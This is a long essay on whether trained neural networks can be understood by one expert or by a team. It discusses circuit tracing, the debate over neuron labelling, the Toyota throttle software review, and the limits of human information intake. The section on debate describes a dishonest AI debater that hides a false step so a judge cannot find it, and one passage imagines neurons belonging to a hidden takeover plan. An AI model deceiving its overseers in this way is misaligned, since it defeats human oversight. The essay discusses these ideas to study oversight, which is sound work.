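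### The same model can become harder to read

Training can change how hard a system's answers are to check, even if the system stays the same size. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied solutions that models from the GPT-4 family wrote to grade-school mathematics problems. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. No contractor worked for more than four hours, to limit learning and fatigue.

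The researchers first rewarded the model only for reaching the right answer. It got better at the problems, but the contractors became noticeably slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. Late in training, much of its text was unintelligible even when the answer was right. The researchers then tried a different procedure, which also rewarded the model for solutions that a much smaller model could check. By the end, the contractors could judge the solutions as well as they could before training. The model also solved more problems than at the start, though fewer than the version trained only for correctness.

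This result concerns the legibility of an answer, not of the mechanism that produced it, and 45 seconds is very little time. But it is a reason to be careful with the word "complex". Someone reading the hard-to-follow solutions might have blamed the size of the model, when the cause was what the researchers had rewarded.

The research with human readers described so far dates from 2018 to 2024, and some more recent studies use no human readers. *ConSim* (2025) measures how well an explanation helps a language model, used in place of a person, predict a model's output, so its scores don't measure how long a person would take.

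*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) studied units that a second network had extracted from an image model's activity, in the hope that each would stand for a single concept. Twenty-one participants looked at five images for each of two units, described what the unit responded to, and predicted how strongly it would respond on a three-point scale. One unit responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Participants took 25 minutes on average to do both, so the researchers did not ask about more units.

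At that rate, a person who never tired could study about 190 units in a 40-hour week. That might be enough for a small circuit, but labelling every unit in a large network takes a team or a machine.

### Tracing one answer in a language model

Experts who study real language models don't work through all the arithmetic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed to explain how a model arrived at one token of one answer. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which internal parts of the model contributed to the token and by how much.

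Neurons are hard to use as the parts of such a diagram because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers using units called features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Training keeps most of them inactive, so only about a hundred are active at each token. Many of the features respond to something a person can name.

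The transcoder copies the neurons' behavior imperfectly. When the researchers replaced a smaller test model's neurons with it, the resulting system chose the same next token as the original model only half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. To study a prompt, they add corrections for the transcoder's errors and hold the model's attention fixed at the values it had on that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but the two systems could still reach it by different mechanisms.

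Holding attention fixed makes the influence of one feature on another simple to calculate:

contribution of feature A to feature B = activity of A × weight from A to B

A feature becomes active if the contributions from its incoming connections add up to more than a threshold. Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections. A program removes the nodes and connections that matter least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which is still too much to take in at once.

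The expert spends her time looking at examples of text that activate a feature, labeling the feature, and then grouping features that have the same role. For instance, the test model completed an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three of its features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but the researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter, D, mattered here.

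Finally, the expert checks her account by changing the groups and observing what the model does. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains one path that works out the last digit of the sum and others that estimate its size. Together they produce 95. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as one might expect if it had used 9 + 9 for the last digit. When they did the same to the features for a number ending in 9, the answer should by the same logic have ended in 2, but the model answered 91. These results support the account in general but contradict some of its details.

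The graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why. In the acronym example, the word "National" appears to have almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it acts mainly through attention.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers estimated that understanding one of these graphs took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. They said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few hours" means three or four, and failures took as long as successes, an expert could try 10 to 13 prompts in a 40-hour week and get satisfying insight for about three of them. In a month, she might get it for 10 to 14.

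These figures are useful but rough, because the researchers judged whether their own work was "satisfying" without a fixed test. The hours also leave out the cost of training the transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as significant. Their paper has 27 authors, so an expert who explains an answer in an afternoon is relying on a tool that took a team to build.

Each graph also explains only one token. At three hours per graph, explaining every token of a 1,000-token reply would take 3,000 hours, or one and a half person-years. Many of those tokens would be too predictable to be worth explaining, but an expert who can explain one token may still need a team to explain the whole reply.

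### How the tools have changed since March 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced an open-source library and a public website for making attribution graphs on popular models with downloadable weights. Outsiders could now make a graph without first building the software, but reading one could still be slow. A blog post, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, describes how its author spent several days annotating printed activations by hand before thinking to run related prompts and compare the activity between them. In November 2025, the paper *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* presented a way of grouping features that is meant to reduce this labour.

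The transcoder may be less necessary than it seemed. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing attribution graphs automatically, cites a 2026 result by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be about as sparse as circuits made of specially extracted features. If this holds up, researchers could skip much of the up-front work on some models.

The biggest change is to the grouping step. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it but found no method that could produce the full range of groups they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, August 2026) reports that a language model can form the groups when given descriptions of the features. Its groups scored as well as those made by people on automated measures of interpretability.

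Patel and colleagues also tested the method on questions that require an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for instance, a model may first have to identify Texas. The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 such prompts. The researchers then used it to annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the ones that seemed worth a person's attention.

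The success rates of a quarter and 97% measure different things, so they do not show an improvement. Anthropic's researchers tried many kinds of prompt and judged whether a graph gave them a satisfying account of each. Patel and colleagues checked for one expected step in one kind of question. A language model that groups features in seconds saves an expert a lot of work, but she still has to decide whether the groups are right and whether they explain the answer. There do not yet seem to be 2026 figures comparable to the 2025 ones for hours per prompt or for the share of prompts with a satisfying account.

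A claim that something is too complex for one expert to understand needs a date. In March 2025, it was reasonable to say that an expert had to group the features of an attribution graph by hand. By August 2026, this was no longer true for at least some graphs, although the networks were no simpler.

The evidence supports something like the claim that, in March 2025, experts with Anthropic's tools and a few hours per prompt could not give a satisfying account of Claude 3.5 Haiku's output for about three-quarters of the prompts they tried. Later progress can't make that false, but it could change whether the more general claim, that an expert can't understand a language model's answer in an afternoon, is true. Better tools could make the general claim false for today's models, and it could then be true again of newer models that write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

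## What can a team understand in a year?

A team with a year has hundreds of times as many hours as one expert with a week. How much it gains from those hours depends on how well its members can divide the work. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described two extremes in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). People picking cotton don't need to talk to each other, so twice as many people finish in half the time. But if every worker has to coordinate with every other, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that have to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten workers and 4,950 for a hundred.

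Studying a trained network can be like either of these, depending on what the team wants to know.

### Labelling 307,200 neurons

GPT-2 XL, the language model whose arithmetic would take one person centuries, has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers. Suppose that a person needs five minutes to look at examples of text that activate a neuron and write a label for it. Labelling all of them would take

307,200 × 5 minutes = 25,600 hours ≈ 13 person-years

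At five minutes per neuron, thirteen people working almost independently could label every neuron in GPT-2 XL in a year. One expert could label 480 neurons in a week, or about 0.16% of the total. If the standard is to label every neuron correctly, and five minutes is enough for each, GPT-2 XL is too complex for one expert in a week but not for a team in a year.

The labels don't show how the neurons work together. The number of possible pairs is

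307,200 × 307,199 ÷ 2 ≈ 47 billion

Checking every pair of neurons in GPT-2 XL, at five minutes each, would take almost two million person-years. Neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other, but leaving out those pairs reduces the total by only 2%. Most of the other pairs probably have a negligible effect, and software could find the ones that matter. But even if each neuron had only 50 important partners, checking the resulting 7.7 million pairs would take 320 person-years. Some behaviour may also depend on three or more neurons at once, and GPT-2 XL has nearly five quadrillion groups of three.

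These two calculations help explain a dispute that began on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. His critics mostly doubt that this would amount to understanding the models.

### Neurons that seem to have several meanings

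An estimate of five minutes per neuron looked far too optimistic in 2023, when Anthropic's researchers rated how well they could interpret the neurons of a small one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which Cammarata explains meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

Many neurons respond to things that appear to have nothing in common, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In the most famous example, one neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One way to deal with such a neuron is to give it several labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method that takes the texts that strongly activate a neuron, groups them by concept, and writes a separate explanation for each group.

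Giving a neuron several labels is useful only if the labels are few and make sense. Superposition, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, suggested that they might not be few or make sense. A network needs many more concepts than it has neurons, so it may store each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron then takes part in many unrelated patterns. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. If neuron A is at 0.5 and neuron B is at 0, the pattern means "dog". If A is at 1 and B is at 0.5, it means "apple". But patterns can add up to other patterns. If "heart" were 0.5 on both neurons, a text about a dog's heart would produce 1 and 0.5, which means "apple". The network can avoid most of these errors if concepts that would interfere with each other rarely occur together.

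*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. Polysemanticity is the observation that neurons seem to correspond to several natural features, and superposition is one theory of why this happens. The difference matters because the observation could be correct even if the theory is wrong.

If superposition is the main cause, a team that labels single neurons is wasting its time, because the meaning is in patterns across neurons. Researchers therefore trained second networks, such as the transcoder that Anthropic used to trace single answers, to find these patterns. The results were mixed. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that by 2024–25, different teams had mapped the same model and reported different results. Features that had looked precise also turned out to be vague. One that researchers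 had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

### Cammarata's alternative: recursive generalization

Cammarata helped find the evidence that made superposition popular, and he now thinks that he and others misread it. He looked again at the pictures that activated the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it.

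He explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was reasonable, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were an arbitrary mixture.

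On this view, a neuron may have several related meanings that a person can learn, whereas on the superposition view its meanings have no common theme.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from image networks. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the small ones were broadly legible too, but that their neurons stood for coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has a neuron for each kind. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, the small versions should have been much messier.

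Some of his examples also show why a team might do better than one expert. In a language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in an encoded format. As thezvi quotes him, he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" again. Someone who couldn't do either would have called the neuron polysemantic, but a team can include a Bengali speaker. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had similarly suggested that a researcher who had not studied much thermodynamics might fail to recognise a part of a model that tracks entropy, which a physicist on the team might recognise.

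It is easy to find a common theme after seeing the examples. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, all of which Italy produces. That might be why the neuron responds to them, or the reader might just be good at finding patterns. To find out, one has to predict how the neuron will respond to something new, such as an Italian violin or a Japanese sports car.

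It is also hard to say how long a label takes. According to Head Topics, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he spotted the V shape in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. The five-minute figure is best treated as an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that attracted most attention concern language models:

| Date and model | What the researchers counted | Share |
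|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose activity an automatically written description predicted well | 1.7% |
| 2026, GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| 2026, Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The 2023 figure comes from an OpenAI project that Cammarata started. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a description of the neuron. It then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of other texts, and the researchers scored the description by comparing these predictions with the neuron's real activity. Only about 5,200 neurons had descriptions that scored above 0.7, which means they explained roughly half of the variation in activity. Descriptions written by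 people also scored poorly.

The 2026 figure for GPT-2 XL comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata used modern AI tools and asked how many main meanings each neuron had. If the sample was random, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. But a neuron could have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test, because its description might not predict its weaker responses. The network is the same, so the increase from 1.7% to 70% must be due to the tools and the measure, but the figures don't show how much is due to each.

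The figure for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, differs in two more ways. The model is newer and larger, and Cammarata counted poles instead of neurons. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activity, and each direction is a pole with its own job. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one in each direction, would count as two poles with one job each. In this preliminary audit, about another 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand 2–4%.

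Cammarata says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people related to him. Whether it responds to one thing or several depends on how one counts the weak responses. He writes that he doesn't think a single score is very important, and that he included one because early readers wanted a rough number. thezvi, who views the essay favourably overall, also warns that the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

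Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles. Labeling them all at five minutes each would take about 137 person-years. Researchers would not yet understand between 66,000 and 131,000 of the poles, a small share but enough that something important could go unnoticed.

### Testing the labels

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire published more detailed tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Cammarata is a co-author. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. AI agents experimented on the neurons and described them, and another model used the descriptions to make predictions.

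The second model was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information, but the test is fairly easy because a random passage usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. A 5% error rate would also produce many false alarms in practice. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the error rate is the same for both kinds of passage, a model using the description would correctly pick out 95 of 100,000 passages and wrongly pick out about 5,000.

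A harder test was to predict a neuron's activity token by token. Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the researchers measured how much of the lost performance they could restore with activity simulated from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, they recovered 73% of what could be restored. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions fit only the examples already seen.

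Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the others, but they acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion to researchers at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

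A team has a much better chance of labelling a language model's neurons than it seemed to have in 2023. AI agents now do most of the work, and whether people can rely on labels they have not checked is a separate problem.

### What the labels leave out

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

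Cammarata had anticipated part of this objection. He describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and also appears to respond to unrelated things. In many of those cases, the next word turned out to be "boat", which his tool had missed because it looked only at earlier words. The cat-and-car neuron is less clear. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, since a neuron that detects cats and cars because both have a V shape could reasonably count as having one meaning or two.

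Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. This objection applies however meanings are counted. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and nobody would learn this from either label. Even a model as small as GPT-2 XL has 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many for people to check by hand.

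Cammarata thinks that understanding accumulates. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every correct answer limits what the others can be. A neuron's label has to fit the labels of the neurons that feed into it and those it affects, so he thinks understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the part one cares about. He calls the possibility that this is most of what researchers need "highly speculative".

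The crossword comparison is a good reason to expect that errors in labels will become easier to find. It helps less with Nanda's example, because the labels "pointed objects" and "socks" could both be correct. The problem would be in what the model does when both neurons are active, and a consistent set of labels might not describe that.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, gives some evidence about how many neurons have to be considered together. It reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. These form 4,950 pairs, which one person could check in about ten weeks at five minutes a pair. A small team could therefore study every pair in a circuit of this size and have most of the year left.

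Whole models are harder to understand. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in their model's experts at each token, which left 320 neurons in each layer and raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But 320 neurons in one layer and 320 in the next still form 102,400 pairs, and checking those pairs for a single token would take one person more than four years.

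inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this measurement on 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed at each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token was about twenty times higher. A person who wants to follow what the model is doing has to deal with the number, not the share.

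Labels can also miss information that depends on the exact activity of many neurons together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons are generally related to the fact. In *the world inside neural networks*, Cammarata's own company, Goodfire, describes a model that represents a car's position on a hill. When researchers moved the internal activity in a straight line from one position to another, the output became garbled along the way and the car sometimes jumped to a different place, which they could not have predicted from a list of the neurons involved.

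Cammarata and Nanda apply different standards. The evidence since October supports the claim that a team with AI agents can usefully describe most neurons in a large model, but not the claim that a team can guarantee that no combination of neurons does something harmful. One observer quoted by thezvi said that the most excited reactions came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field thought the essay was "fine". This would make sense if the researchers had never thought that labeling neurons was the whole problem.

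### Knowing what no member knows

Even if a team of thirteen labelled all of GPT-2 XL's neurons, each member would have seen only a thirteenth of the network. Whether the team would then understand the network depends on whether a group can understand something that no member understands.

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) uses the example of a physics paper with 99 authors that reported measurements of charm particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then analysed 2.5 million pictures to find 47 relevant events, and one group spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how others had arrived at a given number in the paper. No one could have done the experiment alone, and no one had all the evidence for its conclusion.

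Hardwig thought this leaves two options. Either each physicist knows the result without having the evidence, because each has good reasons to believe that the others have it, or the community knows the result and no individual does. He thought either was better than saying that nobody knows it, which would mean that much of modern science is not knowledge.

His argument is about knowing that something is true, and understanding may require more. I might know from a trustworthy colleague that a certain neuron detects V shapes without being able to say what would happen if someone changed it. But a team that can divide the labour can pass a test by sending each question to the member who can answer it. Questions that depend on several members' parts are harder, because someone has to notice that those parts are connected.

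Mathematicians faced this difficulty with the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification is a theorem that every finite simple group either belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

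The classification of finite simple groups can be stated in a paragraph, but its proof takes up more than 10,000 pages. About 100 mathematicians wrote it in several hundred papers, most of which date from the 1950s to the 1980s. They could do this because the proof can be divided into cases. In the early 1970s, Daniel Gorenstein proposed a series of steps for the proof, and different people worked on different types of group. Each result had precisely stated assumptions and conclusions, so a mathematician could use it without having followed the argument.

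Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but the case of the quasithin groups depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished or published. Other mathematicians had reasonably believed that a colleague had dealt with it, so for about two decades the best-informed people in the field were mistaken about what they had collectively proved. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled the case in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

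The theorem turned out to be true, and no group was missing. But the episode shows that a whole community can overlook a gap between its members' contributions, even in a subject with unusually strict standards. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began work on a more unified proof, partly so that later mathematicians could check the result without working through hundreds of papers. The first volume appeared in 1994, and the series was still unfinished thirty years later.

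A team that labels neurons has some advantages over these mathematicians because it can run experiments and switch off parts of the network. But its results are much harder to combine. A mathematical lemma includes the exact conditions under which other people can rely on it, while a label like "this neuron detects V shapes" leaves out how the neuron behaves when it is only slightly active and what later neurons do with its output.

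### Ten months with Toyota's throttle software

In 2010, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the United States, asked NASA to find out whether electronics could be causing Toyota cars to accelerate when drivers did not want them to. Drivers had reported this problem, and some people had died. Software in these cars controlled how far the throttle opened. The government needed a team to reach a conclusion about this complex system in less than a year.

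NASA's engineers began in the spring of 2010, and the government published their report in February 2011, about ten months later. The team included specialists in computer-controlled systems, software and electromagnetic interference. They examined more than 280,000 lines of code, used programs that search code for common errors, built models of parts of the system and tested cars. Toyota also helped them.

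This software was a much easier target than a trained network because people had written it for a known purpose and could explain it. At ten seconds a line, one person could read 280,000 lines in under 800 hours, so reading the code was not the main difficulty.

NASA's engineers found no electronic flaw that could produce the large throttle openings described in reports of dangerous high-speed acceleration. They did find that two pedal-sensor faults together could open the throttle, but they saw no sign in the warranty records that this was happening to drivers. They wrote that the throttle system was too complex for anyone to realistically prove that it could not cause unintended acceleration, and that their failure to find a cause did not vindicate it.

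Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist, later reached a less favourable conclusion after studying the code with a small team for more than a year and a half, for people suing Toyota. In 2013, he testified in an Oklahoma case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. He said a fault in a small part of the computer's memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle, and that the car's safety mechanisms would not reliably detect this. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the memory had hardware protection against such errors. The jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

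A jury in a civil case decides what is more likely than not, so the verdict did not settle the engineering question. Toyota still denied that its software had caused the crash, and Barr had not shown exactly what happened in the car that day. But his evidence suggested that another year of work by a small team could find serious weaknesses that a well-qualified team had missed or judged differently.

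One of Barr's criticisms helps explain why. The software had roughly 10,000 global variables, which are stored values that any part of a program can read or change. A reviewer can often study one part of a program alone if it exchanges information with other parts only in a few specified places. With thousands of global variables, a change in one part may affect almost any other, so reviewers again have to check combinations. Programmers can avoid this by following rules about how parts may interact, but language models are usually trained without such rules.

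### Dividing the judgement itself

NASA's engineers could talk to each other and build a shared understanding of the system. Some researchers have asked whether a group can solve a hard problem even when each member sees only a small piece of it, an approach they call factored cognition. If it worked well, a team could grow without any member having to understand more than a few minutes' worth of material.

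Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tested the idea with people. In its relay experiments, programmers worked on a problem one after another. Each had about ten minutes and had to rely on the notes and code that earlier people had left. If the notes take four minutes to read, only six remain for new work. If they take ten, the relay stops making progress, however many people join it. The group therefore has to keep its notes short, which may be impossible for some problems.

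Ought also studied whether people could divide the work of judging an argument. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. The method caught some of the false claims because their arguments contained a step that was implausible by itself. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps. Ought expected larger arguments and better guidelines to improve the results.

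Training might fix disagreement about single steps, but Barnes and Christiano (2020) described a problem that would remain even if everyone judged their own step competently. They studied debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The person cannot follow the whole subject, but the debaters can break a claim into smaller claims and focus on the one they disagree about. Ideally, a dishonest debater loses because the honest one can point to the false step.

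An argument can be wrong without anybody knowing where the error is. Suppose that a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range in which the smaller factor must lie into 1,000 intervals, and says of each that it contains no factor. Of these statements, 999 are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but not which, so if they pick one at random for the judge to check, there is only one chance in a thousand that it is the false one.

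Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A team that audits a network could face it even if everyone is honest. If each member examines one part and reports that it is very probably harmless, every report may be reasonable and the network may still be harmful. For example, if each of GPT-2 XL's neurons had a label with a 99.9% chance of being right, we would expect about 307 labels to be wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

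Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each smaller claim is true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues about that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

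In the example of the large number, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 statements a probability of 99.5%. If it treats them as independent, the probability that all of them are true is

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

The estimator can therefore accept that every step is very likely true and still reject the conclusion. A dishonest prover who doesn't know which statement is false will find it hard to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

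An honest prover could have the same difficulty. If the number were prime, all 1,000 statements would be true, and the prover would have to show that 99.5% was slightly too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove their result only for stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the steps do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. For such arguments, an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent. This mathematical result is about idealised debaters and assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly.

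Some claims about a network may well have stable arguments. For example, an estimate of its average accuracy will hardly change if a team is wrong about a few neurons. An argument that no combination of neurons will ever cause a disaster is much less likely to be stable if it checks the combinations one at a time, because a single mistake could make the conclusion false. To establish such a claim, a team needs an argument that covers many combinations at once, and hiring more people to write labels won't produce one.

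## Does a trained network have a description short enough for people?

To cover many combinations of neurons at once, a team needs a description of the network much shorter than a list of its parts. How much shorter depends on how much information a network can store and how much people can take in. Researchers have published rough estimates of both.

### Ten bits a second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits a second in a wide range of tasks. For example, a fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded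 learn its arrangement at a similar rate. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so learning which one it is in takes about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second.

At 10 bits a second, one expert in a 40-hour week takes in

40 × 3,600 × 10 = 1.44 million bits

and 50 people who each work 2,000 hours in a year take in

50 × 2,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 billion bits

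*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many bits a network can store. The researchers trained small language models on random strings. A random string has no pattern, so a model can only get better at predicting it by storing it, and the improvement shows how many bits the model has stored. The models stored more when given more strings, up to a limit roughly proportional to the number of weights, typically about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored at most about 25 million bits.

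If a model with a trillion weights can also store 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 3.6 trillion bits, a thousand times as much as the team of 50 could take in during a year. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 30 billion bits, about 1/120 of what the model could hold.

### How wrong could these numbers be?

Ten bits a second is probably too low for someone who is reading. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28–45 bits a second for reading English and 30–50 for recognising objects, but only about 5 for memorising binary digits. These rates also depend on what matters to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key counts as information but pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

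Other assumptions favour the team. Several measurements come from record holders, who kept up their rates for seconds or minutes. The calculation assumes that 50 ordinary people could keep up those rates for a year, remember everything, and never study the same material twice.

Experts might also absorb patterns without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister reply to a version of this objection by citing an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The wiring of the kittens' visual cortex changed, but even a perfect adjustment to the new range of angles would have required only about two bits. A visible change in the brain therefore need not involve much information, but an expert who has looked at thousands of neurons may still have learned more than she can report.

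The figure of 3.6 bits per weight comes from models with 100,000 to 20 million weights, so applying it to a model with a trillion means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. Morris and colleagues did use it to predict how easily one could tell whether a text was in the training data of models with up to 1.5 billion weights, and most of the predictions were close. They call the figure a lower bound on capacity because a better training procedure might have stored more, but an earlier study by other researchers found only about 2 bits per weight. A model trained on ordinary text may also hold less than its capacity.

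This is how long the team of 50 would need for a trillion-weight model under different assumptions:

| Bits a person takes in per second | Bits stored per weight | Years for 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 556 |
| 45 | 3.6 | 222 |
| 45 | 2 | 123 |

Even under the most favourable assumptions, the team would need more than a century to take in everything a trillion-weight model stores. If understanding the model means taking in all of it, the model is too complex for the team, and no single person could do it in a lifetime either. But 50,000 people could divide the work and finish in a year, so if divided understanding counts, the model is not too complex for humans in principle, even by this standard.

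### A short description can still be hard to understand

The same calculation is far too optimistic for small networks. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 432-parameter network that ARC's specialists failed to understand holds about 1,600 bits, which a person could take in within three minutes. Even at 32 bits per parameter, it would take only 23 minutes. The specialists could easily have memorised the whole network, but that would not have helped them understand it.

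The calculation measures how long people need to absorb a description that is already in a usable form. It leaves out the work of finding one, which is most of what interpretability researchers do.

A large store of information isn't necessarily hard to understand. A big city's telephone directory contains millions of digits that nobody could learn, but a child can understand how it works because the same rule of alphabetical order applies to every entry. If a trained network uses a few general procedures to look up and combine what it has stored, people might understand those procedures without knowing most of the contents. If it uses a different procedure for every kind of content, studying the procedures instead of the contents won't help much.

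### Lillicrap and Kording's argument

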